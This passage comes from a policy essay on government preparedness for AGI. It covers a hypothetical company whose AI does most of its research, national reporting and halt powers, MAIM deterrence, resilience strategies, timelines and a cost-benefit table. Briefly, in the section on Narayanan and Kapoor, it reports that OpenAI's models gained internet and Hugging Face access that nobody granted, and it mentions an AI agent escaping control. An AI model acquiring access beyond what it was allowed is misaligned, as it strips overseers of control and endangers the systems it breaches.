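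The next target could be a government network. In *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former officials and security experts say that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could open similar routes into federal systems. If agencies have written the playbooks, they would apply to such a breach.

### A company that automates its research

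Suppose that in the spring of 2027 a leading developer tells its government that AI now does 80 per cent of its AI research. The developer has released nothing new and harmed nobody, and it intends to continue.

Officials would first have to work out what the 80 per cent figure means. In a simple model, AI does its 80 per cent of the research almost instantly and people do the other 20 per cent at their old pace, so research goes at most five times as fast. If AI did 95 per cent, the limit would be 20 times. The remaining human work therefore matters more than the headline share, and a useful assessor would ask what people still do, how long it takes them and whether they could refuse to approve a result. The assessor could also ask the company to do its research without AI for a week and measure how much it slows down.

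In the United States, the company would not have to tell any federal body, since Covino and colleagues found no federal requirement to report on internal models. Its summary to California might mention the change. In practice, its executives would probably call the White House or the Super Intelligence Force. CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could assess the claim if the company let it in. Nobody clearly has the power to order a halt, though the president might find that power in an emergency law. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its models on national security grounds and later lifted the restrictions, according to *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control*, a report by the Romanian news agency Mediafax that doesn't give the legal basis. A similar order would do little here because the research happens inside the company, and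 serving fewer customers could even free up computers for it.

A British company would have no specific duty to report either, but would probably contact DSIT, the technology department. The AI Security Institute could judge the claim better than most public bodies in the world, but only with the company's permission. To order a halt, ministers would have to stretch emergency powers to cover a danger that had not yet caused any damage. If the computers were in the United States, ministers could only advise Washington.

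China's published framework covers the danger of AI escaping control, but none of the Chinese documents described earlier requires a company to report that AI is doing its research. The company would presumably tell the regulators or ministry officials it already deals with. They could ask state-backed institutes to check the claim, although no document gives an institute that job. The party leadership could almost certainly stop the work within days, so its main problem would be finding out about it.

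In the United Arab Emirates, the company would probably be a foreign one using the Stargate UAE data centre. None of the Emirati strategy documents specifies whom it should tell or who would assess the claim. It would most naturally tell Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser. He also chairs MGX, which owns shares in AI developers that could lose value if he ordered a halt. He or another senior official might be able to have the data centre's electricity cut off, but the developer could move the work to its computers in the United States.

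In all four countries the company decides when to report, and in three of them it also decides whether to give a competent assessor access. A government could improve this with a one-page document that names the recipient of such a report, the records that assessors must see within a week, and the official who decides if they disagree. It could then rehearse the decision with the real officials in an afternoon, using the format of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of these exercises, in which participants receive a crisis scenario, discuss options with someone playing the national security adviser and recommend a course of action to the president.

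### RAND's six strategies

Researchers disagree about what should fill the gap. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, another RAND paper, call the AI Action Plan a wide-ranging outline of short- and medium-term steps. In their view, relatively little attention goes to a comprehensive strategy for AI and "its ultimate expressions", including AGI and superintelligence. They offer six archetypal strategies, meaning simplified ones that each pursue a single goal. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary written by ChatGPT, lists them:

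1. Preserve responsible American leadership in AI technology.
2. Spread AI through the domestic economy faster.
3. Make the United States the hub of the world's AI networks, such as chips and cloud computing.
4. Ensure safety and alignment at home.
5. Maximise the shared benefits for Americans.
6. Maximise the shared benefits for the world.

The fourth is the only one whose main purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. It also conflicts with the others, since licensing models would probably slow both invention and adoption. A government would have to decide how much speed to give up, a question the Action Plan mostly avoids by treating safety as a way to win.

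Mazarr and Agachi end with several "no-regret" steps, meant to be worth taking whichever strategy a government later chooses. The ChatGPT summary recommends a permanent centre for national AI strategy, safety institutions that can enforce rules and respond to incidents, and retraining for workers, but doesn't identify these as the no-regret steps. The strategy centre would probably qualify, but an enforcement agency might not, because a government that later prioritised speed could well regret creating one.

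Jackson tries to reduce the conflict between safety and speed by measuring success as net benefit, which is AI's gains minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. In an invented example, one country gains $100 billion a year from AI but loses $40 billion of it to accidents. A second country starts a year later, gains the same amount each year and loses only $10 billion. Its total net benefit matches the first country's by the end of the first country's third year and is higher after that. This gives an official who cares only about competition a reason to fund resilience. The argument is weaker for an accident severe enough to end the competition.

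### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a state close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether it succeeded or lost control. Those rivals could sabotage its project by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. If every government knows this, none should dare to make a bid for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They say it describes the position the great powers are already in and is not a call to attack anyone. Their strategy combines MAIM with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening the economy and armed forces.

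MAIM addresses a risk that most of the national plans don't cover, but it would require a great deal from intelligence services. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that rivals would watch each other so intensely that they could easily misread what they saw, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." It proposes assuming instead that AI will advance through many uneven steps. In that case, a government might never see a clear moment when sabotage was justified, and it might strike too early or keep putting off the decision.

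*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic to MAIM, because mutual deterrence would slow both sides. The paper still argues that sabotage could escalate into war, and would delay advanced AI without stopping it for good. It also raises the problem that if AI projects become very hard to sabotage by cyberattack or other quiet means, only the threat of missiles would remain. Protecting a laboratory's weights from spies also makes the laboratory harder to sabotage quietly, so good security could leave rivals with only the most dangerous option.

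*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) favours making the AI industry and its infrastructure more resilient. It draws on developments that stabilised the superpowers' nuclear rivalry. A country that expects to survive an attack, or a rival's breakthrough, has less reason to strike first. Resilience seems the safer of the two approaches for a government to plan around, because much of the work would also protect data centres from storms and criminals.

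### Resilience instead of planning for superintelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should spend less effort on superintelligence. They want policymakers to concentrate on resilience, the capacity to deal with harm wherever it comes from, and to reject nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They write that the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread, and that a society relying on restrictions would be badly exposed if a model leaked.

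Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, because further measurements could settle whether it would hit. The risk of nuclear war is different because more observation is unlikely to resolve it. Since research could settle the question about AI, it is worth paying for, though a government might also want a contingency plan while it waits for the answer.

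Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience policies into four groups. The first three would help whatever happens to AI. One protects institutions such as a free press and fair labour markets, another builds expertise in government, and the third includes early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth group includes promoting competition, releasing models openly and having several regulators, which they admit might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course, but they don't specify what evidence should prompt a change. Criteria for changing course are most needed for this fourth group, because an open release can't be undone.

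The attack on Hugging Face supports parts of their case. The company's own defenders stopped it, largely with the help of AI, and safeguards on the leading commercial models got in their way. But the attack also weakens their argument that an AI system would have to prove reliable in minor work before anyone gave it access to important decisions. OpenAI's models gained access to the internet and to Hugging Face without anyone having given it to them.

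Their later essay sets out when a government's response counts as extraordinary and so needs a stronger justification. Such a response tends to act before any harm has occurred, to restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and to bypass normal lawmaking. Halting the company in the worked case would meet the first condition. The second hardly applies, because a company whose AI improves itself would be the source of the danger. The third would apply if a president used emergency powers, but not if a legislature had already passed a law for the purpose. Their criteria therefore favour passing such a law early.

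Kapoor and Narayanan say governments neglect resilience because it requires legislators to pass laws and find money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and companies to improve their defences. By contrast, a president can restrict a few AI companies with an order. The weakness of their approach is that it depends on the kind of government they say the United States lacks.

### Whether naming AGI starts a race

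One objection to any AGI plan is that it could make the danger worse. If a government declares AGI a national goal, its rivals may rush to get there first and neglect safety. South Korea's planned superintelligence institute is already partly a response to what the country's officials believe the United States is doing. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* objects to treating AGI as a finish line. It expects the competition to resemble a marathon, which countries win by spreading AI through their economies, and argues that preparing for a sprint leads to bad policy.

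This is a strong objection to making AGI a target, but it has little force against planning for its risks. A state that announces it will build AGI by 2030 gives its rivals reason to hurry. If it instead commits to limiting automated research at a specified level, and to disclosing if it reaches that level, rivals have some reason to slow down, particularly if they can check.

Some writers dispute that a race must be dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the powers more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race with game theory and finds that dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation once players take them into account. A published plan might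 make cooperation easier, since a government is more likely to work with a rival on a danger that the rival has acknowledged in writing.

### Planning without an agreed date

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ too much to give planners a deadline. In the Forecasting Research Institute's latest survey, published in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong forecasting record, in 2047. The institute set a high bar for AGI, requiring it to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is underestimating progress.

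The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects much faster change. In April 2026 it estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person, doubles every four to four and a half months. If systems can do a one-day task now and this trend holds, they will be able to do tasks of six to eight days after one year and 40 to 64 days after two. The trend could slow, and real jobs are messier than test tasks, so this estimate does not give a date for AGI. But if the trend holds, some form of automated research would arrive well within the life of a strategy that runs to 2030.

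A ministry would leave AGI to its successors if it believed only the experts' median, and would work on little else if it believed the faster trend. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* advises national security leaders to be ready to adapt their plans this decade, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI. Governments can do this by asking how long each measure takes to prepare and how much harm or expense it would cause if introduced too early. A reporting duty for automated research would cause little of either even if AGI came in 2050, so a government can introduce it now. A good testing office takes years to staff and is useful in the meantime. A tax to replace lost wages would be harmful if introduced decades early, but officials could draft it and specify the unemployment rate at which the legislature would vote on it.

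### A break-even calculation

Suppose, as an illustration, that a $100 million programme would avert $10 billion of losses if AGI came and would achieve nothing otherwise. On average, it breaks even if the probability of AGI is 1 per cent, because 1 per cent of $10 billion is $100 million, and it is worth its cost at any higher probability. The forecasting institute's medians together imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so even its slow timeline would easily justify the spending.

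The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The programme has only a one in five chance of working | 5% |
| AGI would come in 24 years, and future losses count for 3% less each year | About 2% |
| The programme costs $100 million every year for 24 years | 24% |
| It costs $100 million once, and saves $50 million even without AGI | 0.5% |

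The last row shows why capability-neutral measures are attractive, and the second row shows why a vague programme is unattractive. Nobody knows how likely an AGI plan is to work, and that probability matters as much as when AGI arrives.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but AI risk has neither a record of similar cases nor a precise model. Personal estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. A policy's effects are also uncertain, and it could increase the losses it was meant to prevent. Their objection is most serious when the forecasts fall on both sides of the break-even point, and matters less for the basic example, where a government needs to believe only that the chance is above 1 per cent.

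The calculation also leaves out harms that don't appear in a budget. An office that tests models and writes contingency plans restricts nobody, but a licensing system with the same budget could keep useful products off the market and limit what people may research. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can measure in money what citizens lose when a state restricts them because of a danger that reasonable people dispute. The worst outcomes are just as hard to value. A bad hurricane can cause $10 billion in losses, but no sum would describe the loss if AGI killed a large part of humanity.

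The calculation also leaves out who pays and who benefits. If Britain spent the $100 million and mostly averted losses in other countries, the programme might be worth its cost globally but not to the British Treasury. Several governments could share the cost, as they already do for the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project.
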